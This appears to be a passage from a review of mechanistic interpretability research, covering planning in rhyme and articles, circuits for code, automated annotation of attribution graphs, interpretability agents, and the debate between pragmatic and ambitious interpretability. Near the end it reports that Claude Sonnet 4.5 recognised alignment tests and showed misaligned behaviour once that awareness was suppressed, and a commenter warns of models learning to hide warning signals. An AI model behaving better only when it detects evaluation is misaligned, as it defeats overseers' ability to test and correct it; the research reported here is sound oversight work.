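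To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave the model only the second line, with its last word deleted, and asked it to fill the gap. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even without the first line. If the model had chosen the earlier words to prepare for the rhyme, it should fill the gap with a word that has the same rhyme more often than chance. All 23 models did so. When the line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, they produced that rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

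The table compares the six studies of rhyme.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Effect on the rhyme | Do earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features at the line break | Yes | Yes |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Word features at earlier tokens | No | No |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Average state at the last word or line break | All at the last word, two sizes strongly at the line break | Yes |
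| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Sound features at the end of the first line | Yes in 8B and 14B | Little |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Whole state at the last word or line break | Most at the last word, one at the line break | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Word features or whole state at the line break | No | No |

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from testing different positions. Ma and Rui also changed the rhyme in small models when they intervened at the last word, succeeding in 37 per cent of cases for Gemma 3 1B and 59 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The measurements are therefore broadly consistent, and the dispute is about whether an effect at one position or the other counts as evidence of a plan.

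A change of rhyme is weak evidence of planning on its own. Changing the model's state at "fright" is much like changing the word in the prompt, and a model that doesn't plan would also switch rhymes if it attended to that word later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes a circuit in the larger Qwen3 models that includes this later attention. Features that detect the approaching end of the second line make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound to match.

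Gemma 2 9B uses the line break and Llama 3.1 70B does not, so scale alone doesn't determine whether a model uses it. Gemma 3 27B can use more than one route. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to either the last word or the line break alone, but failed when they blocked both. This resembles the OR in which either of two chains can produce the answer.

The disagreement over backward planning is harder to resolve. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that suppressing one rhyme's sound features and boosting another's changed the final rhyme in the larger Qwen3 models. The intermediate words changed too, but with the steering still on, the models produced the new rhyme about as often after the original words as after the changed ones, so the changed words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

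The two tests measure different things. In the Qwen3 experiment, the model could get the steered rhyme from the first line, so helpful wording in the second could add only a little. Maar and colleagues removed the first line. This makes even slight preparation detectable, but the test may also pick up shared subject matter. For example, a first line ending in "night" could lead the model to write a second line about the sky, which would make "light" a likely ending even if the model had not planned the rhyme. Removing the first line from the Qwen3 couplets, and comparing lines on the same subject with different rhymes, would help to separate these explanations.

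Both results would also make sense if models usually prepare for a rhyme only a few words ahead. In some Qwen3 14B couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Activating such features in ordinary stories sometimes made the model write whole phrases, such as "had a recurring dream". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that attention heads 30.3 and 31.15 carry much of the rhyme information to the second line, accounting for 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect word choice only near its end.

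Jacopin also objects to comparing steering strength between models. The steering vector was about 4 units long in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier makes a much larger change in Gemma. Maar and colleagues argue that the average difference between two sets of prompts gives each model a natural scale. The objection affects rankings of models more than the finding that the last word controls the rhyme.

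### Articles and answers to questions

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a simpler case of planning. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Qwen3 14B chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a".

Attribution graphs contained features for "accountant" that led to features for the article. Switching off such features made models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made models that had failed much better at it. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

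The article features are an important part of how the "accountant" feature leads the model to write "an". When the researchers froze all the other features, so that the "accountant" feature could only raise the score of "an" directly, the interventions did much less. In "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to choose "is" because the answer is 1. This makes it less plausible that the model is treating a phrase like "an accountant" as one long word. Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". The results were weaker for Spanish "el" and "la", where the features responded to the target word in English, which has no grammatical gender.

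Maar and colleagues found that steering at the question mark affected the articles used by all 23 models. For example, steering from questions about an elephant to questions about a whale made the models use "an" less and "a" more. This is consistent with the failures of small Qwen3 models, because steering can shift a choice that a model makes badly without help. The prompts also began with two worked answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane", which may have helped. A vector built from "elephant" and "whale" questions could encode the article as well as the noun, so this result is weaker evidence of planning than the "accountant" features.

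These plans extend only one or two words ahead. In a small further experiment, Maar and colleagues found signs that Gemma 3 27B makes a verb agree with an answer several tokens away. Nainani and colleagues also report planning in some short programming tasks.

### Plans with several steps

Each plan in these studies has a single target, such as a word, a number or a sound. None of the studies describes a circuit in a language model for a plan with several steps, in which one intermediate goal leads to the next. The small transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths through trees does work backwards through several steps, but it learned only that task.

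The closest example in a language model comes from written reasoning. Anthropic reports that when a user gives Claude 3.5 Haiku a hard calculation and hints at the answer, the model sometimes works backwards from the hint and writes intermediate steps that lead to it. The hinted answer shapes several steps, but the user supplied it, and nobody has shown that the model plans the steps before writing them.

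There is also no sign of a general planning circuit. The heads that carry rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to question answering, where head 39.13 seems more important. Qwen3 uses different mechanisms to plan articles and rhymes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that models learn each kind of planning separately, and only when it improves their predictions enough to justify the capacity it takes up. Ordinary training may give models little incentive to plan, because they always see the correct preceding words. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant" without planning for it. Training a model on its own output might create more pressure to plan, since an early mistake would affect the rest of the text.

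## How models write code

Code suits circuit research better than poetry does because its syntax often allows only one correct next token. A Python string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and every open bracket needs a matching closing bracket. Researchers have explained how small models make several of these choices, but they know much less about how larger models write working programs.

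### Argument names in docstrings

A docstring is a note inside a Python function that explains what the function does. It often describes the arguments in the same order as the definition, so a model can predict the next name:

```
def port(self, load, size, files, last):
    """
    :param load: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) traced how a small model without MLP layers predicts the next argument name, such as "files", in a Python docstring. The names were random words, so the model could not have memorised them. It predicted the right one about 75 per cent of the time.

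The model seems to have at least two ways of doing this. It can count the lines and give the third argument, or it can take the argument it described last and give the one that follows it in the definition. To isolate the second method, Heimersheim and Janiak added extra names to the definition, which made counting lines useless. Accuracy fell to 56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. They then used activation patching to trace the heads involved:

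1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies "size" to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from there to "files". The residual stream at "files" now holds a record of the previous argument.
2. In the docstring, head 0.2 appears to record at "size" that "param" came just before. At the last "param", head 1.4 attends to "size" because of this record and copies it to the final position.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match this "size" with the record at "files", then copy "files" to the output.

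The circuit therefore chains two lookups like the one in the induction circuit. The first finds what followed the previous "param", and the second finds what followed "size" in the definition.

Head 1.4 takes part in both lookups, and its role depends on the current token. At a comma it attends to the last few tokens, while at "param" it works as an induction head. It must also attend more to "size" than to "load", since both follow a "param". Head 0.4 supplies the position information this requires through its attention to the start-of-text marker, much as in the acronym circuit. When the researchers swapped head 0.4's attention between the two docstring lines, head 1.4 attended more to "load".

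With only eight heads intact, accuracy was 42 per cent, which preserved about 64 per cent of the full model's advantage over guessing. Adding three more heads raised accuracy to 58 per cent, slightly above the full model's. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72 per cent, so some heads reduce accuracy here too. Heimersheim and Janiak think they found most of the core mechanism, but they say the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance.

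### Counting closing brackets

To finish `print(str(str(str(123`, a model has to write four closing brackets. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied this task in seven models: four sizes of GPT-2, plus Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and CodeLlama 7B. Their tokenizers have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so a model has to get the number right in a single prediction. All seven could write one or two brackets, but most did poorly on three and four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

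Rai and colleagues converted each component's output at the last token into logits for the four bracket tokens, and counted the component as right if the correct token scored highest. In CodeLlama, head 30.0 was right almost every time for each of the four tokens, while the full model averaged 96 per cent accuracy. The head attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open.

Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, only head 30.0 scored at least 70 per cent for all four numbers of brackets. Six heads did so for two numbers, and 27 for just one. Those 27 may not be counting at all. Prompts with the same number of brackets all have the same right answer, so a head that always prefers three brackets would score 100 per cent on the three-bracket prompts and zero on the others.

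MLP neurons have a further limit because the prompt changes only the strength and sign of what each one writes. CodeLlama's neuron 19.11 promotes one bracket when its activation is negative, and both three and four brackets when it is positive. It can therefore help the model distinguish four brackets from one, but not from three.

Rai and colleagues conclude that errors occur when many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones. To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three and four brackets from 0 to about 100 per cent. Amplifying up to 60 heads had the same effect in every model except GPT-2 small, which still failed on four brackets. The same heads worked for every number of brackets, so the change did more than make the models favour longer runs.

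Amplifying 20 heads raised Llama 2's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 11.6 to 17.1 per cent, but changed the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by less than one percentage point.

These results are good evidence that the models already contain the right answer when they fail, but weaker evidence that unreliable components cause the failures, because the reliable heads might be too weak. Switching off the unreliable components would test more directly whether they are the cause. The prompts in each group differ only in the number inside the brackets, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that such artificial data may exaggerate the benefit.

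The researchers did not try to reconstruct a full circuit because too many components take part. In Pythia, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to fix the errors. Amplifying heads that belong to a circuit can also reduce accuracy. GPT-2 medium's accuracy reached about 100 per cent with ten reliable heads amplified, but fell to 4 per cent when the researchers also amplified five heads that a circuit search had found at earlier tokens.

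### Training models to have small circuits

A neuron in an ordinary model is connected to every dimension of the residual stream, so even a simple task can involve a huge number of weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided this by training models in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

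The OpenAI researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86 per cent for the right answer. The circuits' units are much smaller than attention heads. A node is a single neuron or a single channel (one dimension of the residual stream or of a head's queries, keys or values), and an edge is one nonzero weight. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model (one with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well.

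The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key. The query at the final token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote.
3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value. It copies a positive number for a double quote or a negative one for a single quote, and this number determines which closing quote the model predicts.

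This reaches the highest of the scale's four levels for the prompts in the task, because the individual weights show both where the head attends and what it copies. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the model.

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits in two ways. First, they fixed every node outside a circuit at its average over the training data, and the circuit still did its task. This result was nearly guaranteed, because their search rejects any circuit that can't do so. The second test was more informative. They ablated only the circuit's nodes, and performance fell severely, so the rest of the model can't adequately replace the circuit. They say that full confidence would require a stricter test than mean ablation.

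One sparse model uses two attention heads to determine whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`. The first head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and this average serves as a measure of nesting depth. The second head promotes `]]` if the average is above a threshold.

This method can fail on long lists because the average shrinks as the list grows. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. As this predicts, the model mistook a long nested list for a flat one. It also wrote `]]` after a flat list when a comment before the list contained unmatched brackets. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they rely on something similar. The explanation is incomplete because it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with 1,217 further edges.

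A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow it. One head copies the name `current` to the token that gives its initial value, `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, a second head finds that token by matching the name and copies the type. The induction circuit uses the same two steps. Gao and colleagues are less sure of this account and call the circuit only partly interpretable.

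The researchers chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The circuits relate to two of the code problems on Nanda's 2022 list, closing brackets and choosing a method that suits an object's type. Researchers now have a tested explanation of bracket closing in a sparse model and a plausible outline of how models choose methods by type. Neither problem is settled for ordinary models, and none of the studies here covers closing HTML tags, which is also on the list.

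### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. For an already trained dense model, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that represents the type of quote from double to single, then translated this change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment on whether a line should end in a colon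 had a weaker effect.

The dense model in these experiments had only four layers, and the results are preliminary. They show that a direction in the dense model controls the type of quote, but not that the model computes the type in the same way, since two models can compute the same representation differently.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

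### An atlas of Python concepts

Twenty tasks cover only a small part of Python. Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, searched a sparse model from OpenAI for the neurons that respond to each of 106 Python concepts: 43 types of syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in objects, such as `int` and `print`.

Wilam recorded which outputs of each MLP layer were active at the last token of 63,800 short programs, and kept those that were active for a concept in every context. A neuron that responds to `break` might detect only the word, so Wilam also wrote prompts with the keyword in a comment, a string or a variable name. Neurons that responded to the real construct but not to these prompts counted as specific to the concept.

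At the strictest setting, in layer 5, such neurons made up 62.5 per cent of the total for six simple statements, 58.2 per cent for 18 constructs such as loops and functions, and none for built-in objects. These percentages come from small counts, such as 10 of 16 neurons for all six simple statements together.

The six statements (`import`, `from ... import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`) also had similar sets of neurons in some layers. Wilam attributes this to their structure, because none contains an indented block of code. The prompts might also contribute. Each had to combine a construct with a built-in object, but a statement like `break` can't be applied to an object like `int`, so prompts for such statements may share other code that includes the object.

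The atlas calls these sets of neurons circuits but doesn't describe the connections between the neurons. Wilam made no interventions and notes that some of the neurons may not affect what the model writes. The atlas is therefore more useful as a list of places to look for circuits than as a description of them.

### Predicting whether a line is correct

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the shape of a model's attribution graphs reveals when it makes a mistake in its code. Gemma 2 2B wrote solutions to short programming problems, and the researchers drew a graph for each line. They reduced each graph to statistics such as the number of active features, how densely they connect and how much influence comes from error nodes. A classifier then used these statistics to predict whether the line was correct.

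The table shows the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance). The last row uses only the probability Gemma assigned to its own output.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on Java | Tested on C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Java | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| C++ | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Model's confidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The graphs clearly contain some information about errors that Gemma's confidence does not. But a classifier that caught 95 per cent of the wrong lines in Python would also flag 78 per cent of the right ones. Most scores for a new language are close to chance, although He and colleagues conclude that mistakes have a universal signature across languages. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4o judged the lines and the researchers did not run the code to check its judgements.

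The statistics might partly reflect a line's length or the type of statement it contains. The other methods rely on confidence or on the model's hidden states, so comparing against them doesn't rule this out. A classifier given only the length, position and type of each line would be a useful control.

Even a perfect classifier would not explain how Gemma writes code, because the statistics do not describe what the features represent. The study comes closest to an explanation with a single binary search program. Gemma wrote `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, an error that can make the program run forever. Suppressing one feature, which the researchers interpret as "greedy matching", corrected the line. The feature therefore affected the choice in this program, but showing that it causes this kind of error in general would take many more examples.

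### Choosing a programming language

Code models tend to write Python when the user doesn't name a language. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, looked for a small set of components behind this preference in ten models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared Python with Rust, C# and PHP. Each prompt ended with a comment that named the language, and the measure was

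Δ = Σ p(tokens that open the other language) − Σ p(tokens that open Python).

For Rust, for instance, the first sum includes `fn` and the second includes `def`.

The researchers ablated each attention head and MLP layer, then kept the 12 or 40 with the largest effects. They built a circuit from these candidates by patching activations from a prompt in the other language into the Python prompt. They then tested whether the circuit shifted Δ towards the other language significantly more than random sets of components of the same size did. The table counts the combinations of model and language in which each result held.

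| Models and prompts | Candidates | Circuit beats random sets | Patching makes Δ positive | Steering changes the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 12 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Base models | 40 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 12 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Base models, natural code | 12 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Researchers who stopped at 12 candidates would probably conclude that the preference has no compact circuit, while those who used 40 could report several. Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of limits. Even among the six successful circuits, only two shifted Δ by more than 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. The larger shift was 1.25, for PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

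That circuit has only four components, so it would have fit within the limit of 12. The search presumably missed it because some of the four ranked too low when the researchers ablated them one at a time, possibly due to self-repair.

The prompts also have a large effect. The average difference in Δ between the two versions of a prompt was about 1.6 in the artificial examples but about 0.01 in natural code, where the next token rarely reveals the language. The artificial prompts also name the language in a comment, so the experiments mainly measure how models follow that label rather than why they choose Python without one. When the comment was removed, the models still leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 cases, but much less strongly.

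### Whole functions

None of these studies describes a circuit for writing a whole function. The usual method starts from one right token and one wrong token, but there are many correct ways to write most functions. Two correct versions can use different variable names, or one can use a loop and the other recursion.

Whether a token is correct can also depend on code far away from it. In Gemma's binary search, `high = mid` was a mistake because the loop continued while `low <= high`. With the condition `low < high` and a suitable starting value for `high`, the same line would be correct. A logit difference at that line measures which version the model gives a higher probability, but not whether the loop condition affects that probability. Researchers would have to change the condition and see whether the logit difference changes too.

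Activation patching becomes harder over longer outputs because it works best when two prompts have matching tokens at every position, and the tokens stop matching once the model writes different code for each prompt. Tracing each token separately avoids this problem, but a 100-token function would need 100 attribution graphs. Someone would then have to work out how an early choice, such as the type of loop, affects the graphs for the lines that depend on it.

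## The work of explaining a circuit, and the dispute over finishing it

Finding the components that matter for a new task now takes a minute or two of computing time, but explaining what they do takes much longer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing what its parts do and validating the descriptions. Search algorithms and transcoders have automated much of the decomposition, but people still do most of the describing and validating.

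### What a person does after the search

To explain an attention head, a researcher looks at where it attends on many prompts and which words its output promotes, then guesses its role. The researcher next writes prompts for which that guess implies a definite prediction, and patches activations to test it. Often the prediction fails, and the researcher starts again with a better guess.

An attribution graph requires more reading, because someone has to label every feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They then group the features into supernodes and test the main route.

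*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours, citing Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph covers a single prompt, and many turn out to explain little. Nobody seems to have published timings for circuits made of attention heads, but the number of experiments behind the Mary-and-John circuit suggests that it took months rather than hours.

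### Language models that group features

Patel and colleagues tried about the simplest automation possible. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature based on five texts that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the remaining features in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups. Labeling and grouping the features costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for a graph of 585 features.

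They used two tests to compare the results with 15 human-annotated graphs of Gemma 2 2B. In the feature test, another language model is given a description of a group and has to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to it. In the text test, the model has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate a feature in the group.

| Who made the groups | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped per graph |
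|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

Neither test checks whether GPT-5 mini chose the same groups as the people. The feature test also favours GPT-5 mini, because it forms groups from written descriptions and the test measures whether descriptions match. A person might group two features because they do the same job in the graph, even if their descriptions look different. The test's wrong options also come from ungrouped features, which are probably easier to rule out once GPT-5 mini has grouped everything relevant. I think the table shows that the automatic groups are coherent, but not that they are better than the human ones.

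The researchers also ran the pipeline on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the bridge entity and half with a country. It produced a group for the bridge entity in 97. In two of the other three, the pipeline missed features that were in the graph, and in the third there were none. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it.

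This is a better test, but GPT-5 mini is given the prompt, and it could guess from "the capital of the state containing Dallas" that it should look for Texas. The mechanism for arithmetic is much harder to guess from the question, and there the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. The pipeline doesn't use each feature's layer and position or the edges between features, which are a lot of the information a person uses.

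The low cost of automated annotation allows searches that nobody would do by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, then read the top ten themselves and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. They suggest that the model was planning to name a river. This is reasonable, but "North Fork" could activate river features without any plan, and they report no intervention on those features.

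*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the graph. For each MLP neuron, it calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It then groups neurons that are similar on both measures. The usual evidence is the text just around the point where a neuron fires, which can mislead. Beyond the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain when neurons fire.

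A language model then writes labels for the groups, and a second model predicts the profiles from the labels alone. For eight groups in the capitals task, predictions from automatic labels correlated with the real input profiles about as well as those from human labels (0.77 against 0.78), and better with the output profiles (0.81 against 0.65). The pipeline keeps the best-scoring of several candidate labels, which gives it an advantage over a person who writes only one. The automatic labels did worse on the inputs of the "say Austin" group (0.44 against 0.67). Arora and colleagues still choose the number of groups by hand.

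*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* uses fixed rules instead. It names each feature after the word on which it is most active across a set of related prompts, then tests the resulting groups by suppressing the features for one entity and amplifying those for another. It compares the result with an intervention of equal total influence on features chosen without regard to meaning. The other two pipelines would benefit from this control.

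### Agents that run their own experiments

After features are labelled, people still have to run the experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave that work to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives 20 prompts and one component of a known circuit. It proposes three to five hypotheses, chooses experiments (attention patterns, patching, or converting internal states into words), reads the results and repeats until it settles on an explanation. Claude then groups the components by role.

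The researchers tested the agent on six published analyses, including the Mary-and-John, greater-than, acronym and coloured-objects circuits. GPT-5 judged which of the published roles each explanation matched. The agent did fairly well but rarely matched the experts completely. It used about 14 tool calls per component, yet did no better overall than Claude reading a fixed set of results in a single pass.

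Experts' mistakes caused some of the mismatches. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. An agent careful enough not to use the label would still lose marks.

A more serious problem is that Claude had already learned the published answers. When asked about the Mary-and-John circuit without access to the model, it correctly listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads by number. Its list of duplicate-token heads contained the three published ones plus two that don't belong. This knowledge wasn't apparent in the agent's normal work, where Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and didn't reproduce the published roles perfectly.

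To find out how much the agent depended on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Claude's accuracy fell substantially once α passed 0.7, so it was using the experiments and not only reciting, since noise shouldn't affect recitation. Below 0.7 accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise. Even when Claude could not recite a circuit, it could sometimes guess a plausible algorithm from the task, much as GPT-5 mini could guess at Texas.

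### Scoring an explanation without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They exchange the QK matrices of two heads, then separately the OV matrices, and measure how far the output probabilities move (as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD):

distance = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

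A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the head's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.25, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2. The table gives average scores.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
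|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones everywhere, which is some evidence for both the measure and the human analyses. But the measure scores only the grouping, so an agent could group the name movers correctly and describe them wrongly without lowering its score. Self-repair may also make heads look interchangeable when other heads compensate for them, and heads in different layers may do the same job on differently encoded inputs, so that swapping them breaks both. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

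In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoid memorisation by using circuits nobody has written about, and they deliberately leave out the Mary-and-John task. Their benchmark has 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the role of each of 163 components is certain.

The best agent chose the right one of five role labels for 79 per cent of components. Always choosing the most common label would score 44 per cent. Written descriptions did less well, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses from their observations, and most failures came when they had to test them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its code ran without an error, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These circuits average two components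 each. On a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, Claude explained eight components correctly, though it may have read about that circuit before.

### The case for stopping short

Even if explaining circuits took little labour, it would still be an open question whether complete circuits are worth having. In 2022 Nanda wanted at least 20 well-understood circuits, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with him that year by saying that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

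The team's priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to turn out well, and it no longer thinks this requires near-complete reverse engineering. The obstacles it cites include superposition, self-repair, and persistent errors in transcoder-like methods. Models also now use long reasoning and tools, which makes the algorithm to be explained far more complicated. The team suspects that networks contain some legible structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and that the field's successes all come from the legible part.

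Its strongest argument is about how researchers fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by the standard measure, which is how accurately they rebuild activations from a few features. But it didn't know what a given error meant for understanding the model, and it learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. For instance, the team had predicted that classifiers built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and mostly they didn't. So it wants each project to have a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that stands in for a real goal.

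Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, partly because it could recognise them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing a circuit.

### The case for going on

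Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not his team. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment yields a little information, and the resulting picture can be badly wrong, whereas a proper debugger shows all at once which assumptions were false. He also argues that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning, and that future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones.

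The Sonnet example supports Gao more than it might seem to. Google DeepMind itself notes that the subtracted direction might contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this, but settling the question would require some knowledge of what the direction does inside the model, which is the kind of thing circuits are meant to explain.

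Gao also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers could replace a feature's activations with those predicted from its written explanation and see whether the model gets worse. They could also test a circuit by causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of such tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. His main evidence is the sparse models, whose circuits need about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while the Mary-and-John circuit needs 26 whole attention heads. He concedes that comparing new models with existing ones is awkward.

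Google DeepMind would not accept these measures as enough, because it wants ambitious work judged by what it achieves on tasks. A commenter on Gao's post objected instead that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a full answer to one narrow question requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it. The commenter asked why the work should be called ambitious if its goal is only a more reliable answer than other methods give. I find this objection hard to answer when the goal is "full understanding", but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that a better-tested circuit is worth more than a less well-tested one.

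Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods are limited. Once developers act on a warning signal from inside a model, they create pressure for models that don't produce the signal. A deeper account of the model might hold up better under that pressure and show what had gone wrong.

### How far apart they are

Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want it to stop. It responds "Maybe?" to the charge that it is giving up, and agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity. Gao's critic also likes most of the ambitious projects. The disagreement is mostly about what the next researcher should work on.

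The two sides already agreed on a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some practical goal, a definition that either side could adopt. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report of August 2025 by researchers at five organisations, including Lindsey, Ameisen and Nanda, treats attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses that need further tests. It also raises the question of which applications need mechanistic hypotheses as precise as the account of addition in Haiku. That seems to me the central question in the dispute, and nobody has answered it with evidence.

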